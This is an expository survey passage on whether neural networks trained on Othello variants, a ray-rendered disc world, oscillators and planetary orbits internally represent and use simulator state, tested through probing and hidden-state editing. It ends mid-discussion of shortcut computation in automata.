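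### Four rule sets and a world seen through rays

Besides standard Othello, they used three simpler games. (Othello's pieces are "tokens" in what follows, to keep them apart from the moving discs.)

- In adjacent-flip, a player may place a token anywhere next to one of their own, including diagonally. Enclosed tokens still flip, but only 0.27 of them per move on average, compared with 2.2 in the standard game.
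- Adjacent-noflip has the same placement rule but no flips, so a token never changes color.
- Standard-noflip keeps the standard placement rule, under which a new token has to enclose a line of the opponent's, but the enclosed tokens don't flip.

Standard-noflip is much simpler than it looks, because each square can only ever hold one color. The four starting tokens form a small checkerboard, and every legal move extends it. Colors alternate along rows and columns, so a player can enclose only one token at a time, and the new token lands two squares from another of the same color. Tokens on a diagonal all have the same color, so there is nothing to enclose. Games therefore differ only in the order in which the squares fill up.

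In the basic version of Rayworld, the two discs are the same size and move in straight lines for 40 frames, one with a brightness of 0.4 and the other 0.8. The frames never show depth directly, but a nearer disc covers more of the 128 rays and may hide the other. Brodjian and colleagues discarded every run in which a disc would leave the visible area or come too close to the other, so the update rule is exactly linear. They also trained networks on versions with 5, 8 or 16 rays and larger discs, and on one called blink, in which discs vanish for up to 12 frames.

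An Othello edit changes the color of one token after 20 moves. A Rayworld edit moves one disc to a random free position at frame 20 and leaves both velocities unchanged, so these experiments do not test whether an edit can change a velocity. Each network was tested on 1,000 edits.

### Three ways to write a new state

Let h be the hidden state at the latest step, after some layer, and let s* be the simulator state that the edit should produce. Pseudoinverse injection starts from a linear probe, which reads the simulator state as Wh + b. The edit is

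h* = h + α·W⁺(s* − Wh − b).

The expression in brackets is the difference between the target s* and the probe's current output. Multiplying it by W⁺, the pseudoinverse of the matrix W, gives the smallest change to the hidden state that removes this difference. With α = 1, the probe's output after the change is exactly s*.

Gradient steering is the method Li and colleagues used on Othello. It takes 100 small steps

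h ← h − η ∇L(f(h), s*),

where f is a probe with one hidden layer, L its error and η the step size. As in the original study, the edit repeats after every later layer.

The inverse map reverses the probe. It is a small network g, trained to predict the hidden state from the simulator state, and the edit is simply

h* = g(s*).

It overwrites the entire hidden state after one layer, including anything there that has nothing to do with the simulator state.

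All three editors learn only from ordinary runs, by pairing hidden states with simulator states. The outputs are therefore an independent test, except that Brodjian and colleagues chose the best layer and step size for each editor on the same 1,000 cases they report. Choosing them on separate cases changed no score by more than 0.1.

### Edit Index and Edit Fidelity

An edit can make the right change while damaging the rest of the output, so there are two scores. The Edit Index looks only at the part of the output that should change, such as the rays that differ between the old and the new frame. Let d_new be the distance from the edited prediction to the edited simulator's next observation, and d_old its distance to the observation the simulator would have produced without the edit. Both are root-mean-square errors. Then

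Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new).

The index is +1 if the prediction matches the edited simulator and −1 if it still matches the unedited one. Edit Fidelity covers the whole output:

Edit Fidelity = 1 − (error of the edited prediction) / (error of the unedited prediction),

with both errors measured against the edited simulator. A perfect edit scores 1, and an edit no better than doing nothing scores 0.

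Suppose the bright disc should move from one ray to another. The correct values for the two rays change from 0.8 and 0 to 0 and 0.8, and the edited network predicts 0.2 and 0.6. Each ray is off by 0.2 from the new frame and by 0.6 from the old one, so the index is 0.4/0.8 = +0.5. If the rest of the frame is right, the fidelity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. If the edit also puts a false brightness of 0.4 on a third ray, the index stays the same but the fidelity drops to 0.57.

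Brodjian and colleagues call an edit successful if its index is at least +0.4 and its fidelity is at least 0.25. This means the prediction is at least 2.3 times as close to the new observation as to the old one, and the overall error has fallen by at least a quarter. They could have chosen other thresholds, but most of the important results are far from these.

### Which worlds can be edited

The table gives the Edit Index of each editor, with Edit Fidelity in brackets. The two columns for linear probes give their skill, which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to the error of a constant guess. One probe reads the raw moves or frames and the other reads the trained network.

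| World | Probe on raw data | Probe on network | Pseudoinverse | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 (0.70) | +0.83 (0.72) | +0.81 (0.62) |
| Adjacent-flip | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 (0.17) | −0.06 (0.21) | +0.66 (0.49) |
| Adjacent-noflip | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 (0.19) | −0.96 (−0.01) | −0.03 (0.26) |
| Standard-noflip | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 (0.00) | −0.97 (−0.01) | −0.93 (−0.01) |
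| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.31 | 0.87 | −0.10 (0.04) | −0.16 (0.04) | +0.59 (0.66) |
| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.33 | 0.89 | +0.21 (0.00) | −0.07 (0.12) | +0.71 (0.73) |
| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.28 | 0.85 | +0.14 (0.15) | −0.10 (0.14) | +0.81 (0.77) |
| Rayworld, 5 rays, positions in 14 bins | 0.52 | 0.93 | +0.51 (0.30) | +0.60 (0.54) | +0.91 (0.75) |

Every network closed at least 99% of the gap between a guess that ignores the history and the best possible predictor, so poor prediction can't explain the failures.

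In standard-noflip, every probe reads the board perfectly, and no edit has any real effect. An index of −0.95 means the prediction is 39 times closer to the old legal moves than to the new ones. The perfect probe score is little evidence about the effect of training, because the same probes also score 1.00 on a network with random weights. They can do so because the board follows directly from the list of moves when nothing flips.

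Some of this also applies to standard Othello. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much of the board one can predict from move summaries that leave out flips. On the original Othello-GPT, a non-linear probe for black, white and empty was 89% accurate but achieved only 45% of the possible improvement over the best such summary.

A program that predicts legal moves without representing colors shows why the edits in standard-noflip failed. It counts a move as legal if the square is empty, belongs to the player's half of the checkerboard, and has two occupied squares next to it in a straight line along its row or column. It doesn't need to check whose tokens these are, because on the fixed checkerboard the nearer one is always the opponent's and the farther one is the player's own. The program's predictions are perfect, but it has no token color for an edit like "make this token black" to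 change. The network may not use this program, but nothing in its training favored one with colors.

In adjacent-noflip, colors do matter, since a player may only build next to their own tokens. Without flips, no game can produce a board on which a single token has changed color, so unreachable boards could explain the failure there. Brodjian and colleagues tested this by changing one token of each color at once, which keeps the number of tokens of each color correct. The inverse map then scored +0.88 on boards that a game can reach, while both probe-based editors still failed.

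But reachability is only part of the explanation, because an inverse map trained on step 20 alone also handled single, unreachable changes (+0.86). That map worked at steps 18 and 22 but failed at steps 19 and 21, when it is the other player's turn. The relation between the board and the hidden state apparently depends on whose turn it is, even with tokens labeled "mine" and "theirs". The network fails a test that requires one map for all time steps, but passes if the test allows a separate map at each step.

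### Positions that probes can read but not steer

The pattern differs in Rayworld, where the linear probe reads positions and velocities well and the inverse map succeeds, but the probe-based editors fail. With 128 rays, the pseudoinverse edit disturbs the old frame without producing the new one. Its index of −0.10 means that the prediction is about as far from the new frame as from the old one, and its fidelity of 0.04 means that the frame as a whole hardly improved.

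The direction used to read a variable from the hidden state can differ from the direction needed to change it, as in the small network that stores two positions. Brodjian and colleagues therefore measured how the average hidden state shifts when a simulator variable changes, and edited along that direction instead. This also failed, with a best index of −0.02, and so did repeating the edit after every later layer.

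They also ruled out several ways the data could explain the steering failure. With soft-edged discs, which make every small movement visible, the linear probe's skill rose to 0.96, but steering still failed. It also failed when five fixed observers watched the discs from different sides, and in a network that treats each whole frame as one word from a vocabulary of 421, just as the Othello network treats each move as a word.

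A different description of the state did help. Brodjian and colleagues replaced coordinates with bins, each containing the disc positions that light the same rays. On the network with 8 rays, gradient steering rose from −0.07 to +0.59. Evenly spaced bins that ignored the rays gave +0.35 to +0.39, so part of the gain comes from using categories of any kind. The ray-based bins, which were closest to the picture, still worked best, much as "mine" and "theirs" suited the Othello network better than "black" and "white".

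### Where in the network an edit works

In the standard Othello network, the inverse map succeeds only after layers 4 and 5, with indices of +0.57 and +0.81. After any other layer, it makes the prediction worse than no edit would. Brodjian and colleagues also blocked the later layers from attending to earlier moves. Blocking the last two layers raised the prediction loss by only 0.013 nats, compared with 0.076 for the last three and more than 0.258 for the last four. By about layer 5, the network has evidently gathered most of the information it uses from earlier moves, and the remaining layers compute the legal moves from it.

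The Othello result is fairly strong because the inverse map supplies a board and the network's own later layers turn it into the correct moves. The result does not show how the first five layers compute the board.

In Rayworld, the inverse map's index climbs steadily to +0.59 after layer 6 and is still +0.55 after layer 8, where only the output layer remains. That layer only takes weighted sums, so it can't compute which rays a disc covers from the disc's coordinates. The inverse map must therefore be doing the rendering itself at this depth. When Brodjian and colleagues passed the hidden states of earlier layers straight to the output layer, a rough version of the next frame appeared after layer 3 and most of the frame after layer 5. They conclude that the inverse map succeeds by writing this partly rendered frame.

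One control shows how little the success depends on the transformer. It is a network of the same size as the inverse map, trained to produce the next frame directly from the simulator state. It scored +0.61, with a fidelity of 0.66, nearly the same as the inverse map. The inverse map's edits therefore need not pass through any variable that represents position. The simulator's coordinates can control the network because g translates them into something the network uses, which may be a picture.

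The inverse map does more than retrieve similar training examples, since averaging the hidden states of the ten most similar training cases scored only +0.33. The map explains only 34% of the variation in the hidden state at the layer where its edits work best, so much of that variation seems to matter little for the next frame. Brodjian and colleagues got a better hidden state by running the network on a full history in which the disc had traveled to its new position. They copied that state into the original run, which scored about +0.9 from the middle layers on. But the copy replaces the whole hidden state at once, so it doesn't reveal separate variables either.

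They hypothesize that the early layers shift the recent frames along without ever representing a disc's position in the plane, and that the later layers refine the result into the next frame.

### What a perfect predictor has to keep

To explain why a network might do without the simulator's state, Brodjian and colleagues turn to computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, group two histories y and y′ together if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

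y ~ y′  if and only if  P(F | y) = P(F | y′),

where F is the entire future. The resulting groups are the causal states. For the body on a line, the histories 2, 5, 8 and 5, 8 belong to the same causal state, since 11, 14, 17 follows both.

A causal state is a sufficient summary, meaning that someone who knows only the state can predict as well as someone who knows the whole history. It is also minimal, because merging any two causal states makes predictions less accurate. Suppose a coarser summary merges two equally common histories, one followed by a 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A predictor that can't distinguish them has to give a 1 probability 0.5 after both, and its average uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Every summary that predicts as well as the whole history must therefore separate at least the histories that the causal states separate.

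Causal states also have an update rule, in which the current state and the next observation determine the next state. If two histories in the same group moved to different groups after the same observation, their predictions would already have differed before that observation.

The simulator's state s enters through the formula

P(F | y) = Σₛ P(F | s)·P(s | y).

The history gives a probability for each simulator state, and each state gives a probability for each future. Two histories with the same state probabilities P(s | y) therefore share a causal state. Histories with different state probabilities can also share a causal state, because different simulator states can produce the same future observations. P(F | s) is then equal for those states, and a predictor can be perfect without distinguishing them.

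In an extreme case, the body-on-a-line simulator prints only whether the position is even or odd. The simulator has infinitely many states, but only the parities of x and v affect the output, which leaves four causal states. A network could predict the output perfectly for any number of steps without representing where the body is. Representing it would not improve a larger network's predictions either.

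In this theory, "causal" refers only to what regularly follows what, and *Causal blankets* (2020) points out that causal states are guaranteed to support counterfactual claims only in fully observed systems. Causal states are groups of histories, so they don't determine how a network encodes a group or how it reacts to a state that no history produces. In standard-noflip, describing the board with or without colors divides histories into the same groups. The two descriptions differ only on boards that never occur, though Brodjian and colleagues treat this game as a limiting case of a summary coarser than the simulator's state.

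A single hidden state may also hold less information than the network must keep overall. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that a coarser summary may suffice to predict a limited number of future steps. Position 8 with velocity 3 and position 10 with velocity 1 both give position 11 next, so a transformer's final layer could represent them identically and use the earlier positions again one step later. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that training on the next observation alone doesn't force a transformer to compress its history, because attention can access the past at any time.

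Trained transformers may nevertheless keep more information than they need to predict the next step. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on small random processes with hidden states. Using linear probes, without editing the activations, they could read the probabilities P(s | y) even for histories that give the same next-step prediction. In one process with 36 distinct sets of probabilities, this information was missing from the final layer but present in all layers combined.

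### Hiding the next viewpoint

If a network drops whatever its predictions don't require, then requiring more should make it keep more. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extended causal states to systems with inputs from outside. With u for the future inputs, two histories belong together only if

P(F | y, u) = P(F | y′, u)  for every possible u.

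Each additional possible input adds a condition, so it can split groups but never merge them. In Rayworld with few rays, for instance, two positions at different depths may light the same ray. If the next view might come from the side, the network has to distinguish the two positions.

Brodjian and colleagues rendered each frame from a different viewpoint and split the transformer's work into two stages. The first stage read a frame without being given the next viewpoint. The second stage received that viewpoint and predicted the frame from it. In one version, the second stage could use only the hidden state from the first stage, while in the other it could use the whole history. The table shows the results for 8 rays, using the ordinary coordinates.

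| Training | Pseudoinverse | Gradient steering |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed viewpoint | +0.21 (0.00) | −0.07 (0.12) |
| Hidden viewpoint, only the previous hidden state available | +0.55 (0.41) | +0.42 (0.37) |
| Hidden viewpoint, whole history available | −0.79 (0.00) | −0.61 (0.01) |

Both probe-based editors now pass the thresholds, though gradient steering barely does. The last row shows that varied viewpoints alone don't help. A network that can still access the earlier frames after it receives the viewpoint doesn't need a summary that works for every viewpoint. This explanation also fits the failure with five fixed observers, whose views the network always sees in advance.

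With 128 rays the gain was smaller, from −0.02 to +0.20 and from −0.10 to +0.14, and neither editor succeeded. Brodjian and colleagues report no network with the restricted second stage and a fixed viewpoint, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from hiding the viewpoint and how much from forcing the prediction through one hidden state. Even with the viewpoint hidden, the network needs only the discs' next positions, so it could still do without a separate velocity.

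### One step and one architecture

All these scores are for the next observation. In 32 Rayworld cases, an inverse-map edit scored +0.61 on the next frame and −0.63 on the one after, because the transformer went back to using the unedited frames. Brodjian and colleagues could make an edit last by running the simulator backward from the edited state and rewriting the earlier frames to match. This method relies on Rayworld's motion being reversible, and a network that carries a hidden state forward may not need its earlier frames rewritten.

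Every network in this October 2026 preprint is a transformer of the same depth, and recurrent or diffusion models might behave differently. The main results come from one training run per world. Two further, shorter runs gave similar scores for all successful edits, with a standard deviation of at most 0.034 in the Edit Index. The worlds also differ in difficulty, which may affect editing independently of how a network represents its state.

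The account of Rayworld remains a hypothesis. It claims that early layers shift recent frames without computing a position, and that the network gradually refines a picture. The half-finished frames in the middle layers support the second claim. The evidence for the first is mostly that nobody has found a position to steer. To test the first claim directly, researchers would have to locate the shifted frames in the early layers, change one, and check whether the predicted rays move accordingly.

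## Trajectory predictors: which physical method does the network use?

Physicists can predict the motion of a pendulum or planet by adding up small steps, applying an exact formula or continuing a curve. These methods agree for ordinary motion, so a network that predicts it well could be using any of them. Each method computes different intermediate quantities, so researchers can look for those quantities inside the network and compare how well each method matches what it computes. This also extends the tests from the simulator's state to its update rule, which the board-game edits left largely untested.

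### Three ways to advance an oscillator

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, made such a comparison for the harmonic oscillator, a body on a spring. Its position x and velocity v obey

dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = −ω₀²x − 2γv,

where ω₀ sets how fast the body oscillates and γ is the damping. With s for the pair (x, v) and A for the 2 × 2 matrix of coefficients, this is ds/dt = As. They trained small transformers to predict the next pair from the earlier ones. The frequency ω₀ and the time step Δt differ between sequences and never appear in the input, so the network has to infer what it needs from the motion.

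The table shows the three candidate methods. Each method's intermediate is the quantity a network using that method must compute before it can predict.

| Method | Next state | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | weighted sum of recent states s and of the products AΔt·s | AΔt |
| Taylor expansion | sₙ + AΔt·sₙ + (AΔt)²·sₙ/2 + … + (AΔt)ᵏ·sₙ/k! | (AΔt)ʲ |
| Matrix exponential | e^(AΔt)·sₙ | e^(AΔt) |

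The matrix exponential is the exact solution, and the Taylor expansion approaches it as the number of terms grows. For example, with ω₀ = 1 and no damping, a body that starts at rest at x = 1 has the exact state (0.995, −0.0998) after a step of 0.1. The first two terms of the Taylor expansion give (1, −0.1), which is close. For a step of a quarter period, the exact state is (0, −1), but the first two terms give (1, −1.57), and even the terms up to (AΔt)³ give (−0.23, −0.92). The time steps in the training data ranged up to a full period, so an expansion with only a few terms would often have been inaccurate.

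### Four criteria for a method

Kantamneni and colleagues developed their criteria on an easier task, in which a network sees pairs of numbers with y = wx and has to infer w. Applied to any method and its intermediate, the criteria are:

1. A probe can read the intermediate from the hidden state.
2. Networks that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate explains almost all the variance in some hidden state. To test this, one fits a linear map in the opposite direction to a probe, from the intermediate to the hidden state.
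4. Writing a changed intermediate into the hidden state changes the output as the method predicts.

They call the first two criteria correlational and the last two causal, with the third weaker than the fourth. They count the third as causal because, they argue, a network is unlikely to devote a hidden state to a quantity it doesn't use. But the third criterion involves no intervention, so it is also correlational.

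The fourth is also much harder to meet. In the task with y = wx, an edit meant to set w to 0.5 worked in four of 25 trained networks of different sizes, worked partly in five and failed in 16. Some networks had encoded the square of w, which loses the sign, and after the edit their outputs corresponded to both 0.5 and −0.5.

### The evidence for the matrix exponential

The table gives the scores for 25 transformers trained on the oscillator without damping. The first and third rows give the best share of variance explained.

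| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate readable | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Hidden state explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that pass the replacement test | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

In the replacement test, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced a hidden state with the one the linear map generates from the correct intermediate. A network passed if it still predicted better than a constant guess. This is an easy test, and 11 networks passed it with each of the other methods, but the errors were about ten times smaller with the matrix exponential. They then changed Δt, computed the new intermediate, wrote the corresponding hidden state into the network and checked whether the network predicted the motion for the new time step. The matrix exponential again worked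 best, even in the network whose hidden states fitted the other two methods best. Changing ω₀ gave similar results.

The other two methods' intermediates may be readable from the hidden states only because they are related to the matrix exponential, e^(AΔt). Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by generating artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone. The other two methods scored nearly as well on these as on the real hidden states.

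All three intermediates depend on the same two numbers, ω₀ and Δt, and each almost always determines the other two. The three methods would therefore score alike if the map from intermediate to hidden state were flexible enough. The evidence favors the matrix exponential only because the maps are linear, so the class of maps matters as much here as it did for swaps.

A fourth method would also be hard to exclude. Without damping, evenly spaced states satisfy

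sₙ₊₁ = 2cos(ω₀Δt)·sₙ − sₙ₋₁

exactly. This rule needs the last two states and one number, cos(ω₀Δt), which is also an entry of the matrix e^(AΔt). A hidden state generated from the matrix exponential would contain that number, so a network using this rule could pass the same interventions. Probe scores for the matrix's other entries would help, because the rule doesn't need them. Kantamneni and colleagues say only that the network likely uses the matrix exponential, possibly together with other methods. The interventions do show that one can drive some of these networks through it.

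The result was much weaker with damping. The matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variance in a hidden state, about the same as the multistep method, and all three intermediates together explained less than a quarter. Kantamneni and colleagues report no interventions for this case. They suggest the network may use a method outside their list, or may need less precision because the motion dies out. They had also shortened the time steps, which makes approximate methods more accurate. Still, a transformer trained only on damped motion that oscillates could also predict motion too heavily damped to oscillate. The two cases have different textbook formulas, but a numerical method covers both, so the network probably doesn't rely on the textbook formula.

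### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger network, a transformer with 109 million parameters trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had one star and up to ten planets. The input lists the bodies' coordinates at regular intervals, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins. On new solar systems, the squared error of its next-step predictions was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

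Newton's laws determine the next position from a state made up of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To find out whether the network relies on this state, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe. Despite its name, it doesn't read a variable from the hidden state. It examines what the network learns from a few new examples, in these steps:

1. Invent a new quantity that depends only on the state, here a random weighted sum of the state's six components, and label 100 examples with it.
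2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on those examples, which means continuing its training on the new task.
3. Repeat this with 100 different quantities, and apply all 100 copies to the same new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, measure how similar the copies' outputs are.
5. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input, and compare the two sets of similarities.

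If m_D is the network after fine-tuning on dataset D, the similarity of inputs x and x′ is

I(x, x′) = −(average over D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²).

A network that generalizes from the state should treat two inputs alike whenever the oracle does. But the transformer often gave similar outputs for orbits with very different states, and different outputs for orbits with very similar states.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force. After training on the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, it predicted the remaining forces poorly. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a simple formula, to describe its predictions. The correct law is

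F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't even contain the distance. For an oracle that simply averaged the two training examples with the most similar states, the search found the correct law all five times.

### Building the force into the architecture

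Researchers can recover the law of gravitation from a network if one part of it is built to output the force. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network, with a node for each body and an edge for each pair, on 30 years of NASA data for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. For each pair, a small network takes the displacement between the bodies and one learned number per body, and outputs a vector. The architecture applies this vector to one body and its negative to the other, adds up the vectors acting on each body, and divides the sum by that body's learned number to get its acceleration.

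The rest of the network is Newton's second and third laws, so the alignment is fixed in advance, with the vector on an edge acting as a force and the learned number as a mass. Editing the vector must therefore change the acceleration as a force would. Training only has to find how the vector depends on distance and mass, and symbolic regression recovered the correct formula from the edge function. The learned masses had an average error of about 9%, which fell to 1.6% when Lemos and colleagues replaced the edge function with the formula and fitted the masses again.

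Lemos and colleagues showed that orbital data can be enough to find the law of gravitation, but they stress that this was possible only because they built in Newton's laws of motion and other assumptions. They also trained on accelerations directly, while the transformer had to predict positions. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a transformer without those assumptions would use forces.

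### Does failing to predict forces mean there is no force variable?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) describes the result of Vafa and colleagues as a failure to encode the law of gravitation internally. The fine-tuning experiments can't show this, because they test what the network learns from new labels, and fine-tuning may not use a quantity that the network computes in one of its layers.

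Some of the information may also be missing from the data. A planet's acceleration depends on its star's mass but not on its own, so it is almost impossible to infer a light planet's mass from its orbit. The force on the planet, however, depends on both masses. Lemos and colleagues' mass estimates were likewise worst for bodies that hardly affect any others. The oracle has an advantage over the transformer because it receives the masses as part of the state.

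Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this problem. They included two labeled points from every test orbit in the training set, so that only the distance still varied within an orbit. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion depends on both masses, and the search again returned a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ. They rescaled the forces in each orbit to a maximum of 1 in the experiment on our solar system, which removes the masses. The network still failed, so missing information about mass isn't the whole explanation.

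The objection is clearer for the force's direction, which is always from the planet to the star. The input contains both positions, so a network that gets the direction wrong after fine-tuning has the information it needs and must have generalized badly from the labels. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) found that how well a network generalizes depends on the details of its original training. They trained transformers of about the same size on 100,000 orbits, then fine-tuned each with 25 force labels per orbit. They scored direction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, where 1 is perfect. The ordinary network averaged 0.337. Another network, trained to predict displacements relative to the star and to learn how its own hidden state should change as a body moves, averaged 0.544. Neither had seen a force label before fine-tuning.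 Each score comes from a single training run, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

Othello offers a useful check on the method, because edits have shown that a network trained on random Othello games uses a board. Vafa and colleagues applied their probe to a transformer trained on the same task. On scales where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating move sequences with the same board alike and 0.62 for distinguishing sequences with different boards. An untrained transformer did no worse, with 0.71 and 0.84. The Othello network that passed the editing tests was a different one, but the comparison suggests that a low score on the inductive bias probe is compatible with a board that the network uses to predict moves. (The training did help on larger tasks. When fine-tuned to say which color has more pieces, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time,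 compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.)

Vafa and colleagues chose to study adaptation partly because people use such models for new tasks, and partly because internal mechanisms are hard to understand and may not reflect how a model behaves on new data. Their results support the claim that training on orbits didn't make Newton's state the basis on which the network generalizes to new tasks. They don't show whether some layer computes a force during ordinary prediction. Testing that requires looking inside the network.

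### Forces with short contexts, ellipses with long ones

Liu and colleagues began with the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. Because the input sorts coordinates into bins, the network has to learn which bins are neighbors. A linear probe on the learned code for each bin recovered the coordinate with an R² of only about 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A circular orbit plotted from the probe's output becomes a blurred cloud of points. Liu and colleagues think this makes it impossible to compute a force, which depends on distance. But the network may store position in a non-linear form, and its accurate predictions suggest that it has precise information about position somewhere.

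They then trained new transformers on simulated ellipses around a fixed star, this time with continuous coordinates. They added noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the networks to tolerate their own errors. They mainly varied the context length, the number of recent positions the network can use.

There are two natural ways to predict such an orbit. Newton's method calculates the force at the current position and uses it to update the motion. For short time steps, a simple version is

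rₜ₊₁ = 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − GM·rₜΔt²/|rₜ|³,

where r is the planet's position relative to the star, M is the star's mass and G is the gravitational constant. It needs only the last two positions. Kepler's method fits an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continues along it. The intermediates are the force in one case and the shape and orientation of the ellipse in the other. The table shows how well linear probes read them, taking the best layer for each quantity.

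| Context length | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The change was gradual between these lengths. Longer contexts also led to more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise than the force. They conclude that short contexts produce a Newtonian model and long ones a Keplerian model.

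This conclusion rests on probes alone. Changing the context length intervenes on how the network is built, and shows that the length affects what a probe can read from the hidden state. But nobody edited a force or an ellipse in the hidden state to see whether the prediction changed to match. With two positions, the network can't fit a curve to a long history. It could still work out the ellipse, because the star's mass is the same in every sequence and the last two positions then nearly determine the orbit. The force is a function of the current position, which is part of the input, so a probe may find it even if the network never uses it. Probe scores from an untrained network would also help readers judge how much an R² of 0.9 means.

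Two other experiments give reasons to be careful with probes here. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reports that a transformer trained to extract a digit from a number encodes quantities from the textbook solution but forms its answer through a different circuit. In video models, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that disturbing the layers where physical information is easiest to read does not have the largest effect on the video's physics. The layer with the best probe score may therefore be the wrong place to look for the method.

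### Testing Newton against Kepler with swaps

To run an interchange test, researchers would first write both methods as causal models. The variables would be position, velocity and force at each step in Newton's model, and the ellipse and the planet's place on it in Kepler's. Researchers would then look for each set of variables in the same network, using the same class of maps for both, and test the alignments on new orbits.

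A swap is useful when the two methods predict different positions. Suppose a planet moves on a circle of radius 1, with GM = 1 and a time step of 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), so both methods put it at about (0.980, 0.199) next. If we swap in the force from a run in which the star has a quarter of the mass, Newton's method puts the planet at (1.010, 0.199) instead. If the network follows Kepler's method and the readable force is only a by-product, its prediction should stay the same. Swapping only the ellipse should change the prediction only if the network uses the ellipse. Both swaps are necessary because a network could respond to both.

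This test can't be run cleanly on the data that Liu and colleagues used, because their star always has the same mass. The planet's position therefore determines the force, and no input produces a state such as a planet at distance 1 with a quarter of the usual force. The star's mass would have to vary between sequences. The shortest context would then have to be three positions, unless the input includes the mass, because two positions give only a velocity and a third is needed to calculate the acceleration and, from it, the star's mass. The alignment also has to separate the force from the ellipse. Ordinary orbits provide suitable pairs for this, since two planets that pass through the same point at different velocities around equally heavy stars feel the same acceleration but follow different orbits.

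Similar edits are possible in networks trained on physics. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) cites work on large models of physical simulations in which adding or subtracting a single direction in the activations induced or suppressed a behavior such as vorticity, the local spinning of a fluid. Those edits controlled a feature of the output, but testing whether a network uses Newton's or Kepler's method requires controlling a specific intermediate quantity.

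An easier test would change only the input, using the simulator to push the planet onto a new ellipse halfway through a sequence. A network that relies on the last few positions should predict correctly again as soon as those positions all lie on the new orbit. A network that fits one ellipse to 100 positions would mix the two orbits for much longer. Quick recovery in a network with a long context would therefore be strong evidence against ellipse fitting. Slow recovery would be weaker evidence for it, because no training sequence contained a push and the network might just handle unfamiliar input badly.

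## Shortcuts versus step-by-step simulation

A network that fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions can predict the orbit without computing each state from the one before. Similar shortcuts may exist for other simulators. A simulator computes steps 1 to 99 before step 100, but its update rule may allow a faster way to get the same answer, and a transformer with eight layers has little depth for computing all 100 steps in order.

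### What each computation predicts

The simulator updates its state by sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, uₜ), where s is the state and u is an outside input, such as a move. A step-by-step network computes each state from the previous one, so its intermediate variables are the simulator's states, and whatever happened before step t affects later steps only through sₜ. A shortcut reaches the same final state through other variables.

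Parity is the simplest example. The state is one bit, which starts at 0 and flips whenever the input is 1. For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the simulator's bit takes the values 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. A shortcut could count the ones and output 1 because the total, five, is odd. The simulator never computes this count. Another shortcut finds the parity of each pair of inputs (0, 1, 1, 1), then of each group of four (1, 0), then of all eight (1). Along the way, it computes the simulator's bit after two and four inputs, but not after three or five.

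*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the number of steps. This definition doesn't specify which variables the network computes, but it does constrain them. A network that applies one update per layer needs as many layers as there are steps, so a much shallower network has to compute something else.

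### Combining changes before applying them

Liu and colleagues' results cover every semiautomaton, a machine with finitely many states whose next state depends on the current state and an input. Their main idea is to treat each input as a function from states to states, and to compose these functions before applying the result to a state.

Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and there are two shuffles. L swaps the left two objects, and R swaps the right two. For the shuffles L, R, L, L, R, L, R, L, the simulator applies one at a time and produces BAC, BCA, CBA, BCA, BAC, ABC, ACB and CAB. The shortcut combines neighboring shuffles instead. L followed by R moves the first object to the end (a left rotation), R followed by L moves the last object to the front (a right rotation), and two Ls cancel out.

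| Round | Combined changes |
|---|---|
| Inputs | L, R, L, L, R, L, R, L |
| 1 | left turn, no change, right turn, right turn |
| 2 | left turn, left turn |
| 3 | right turn |

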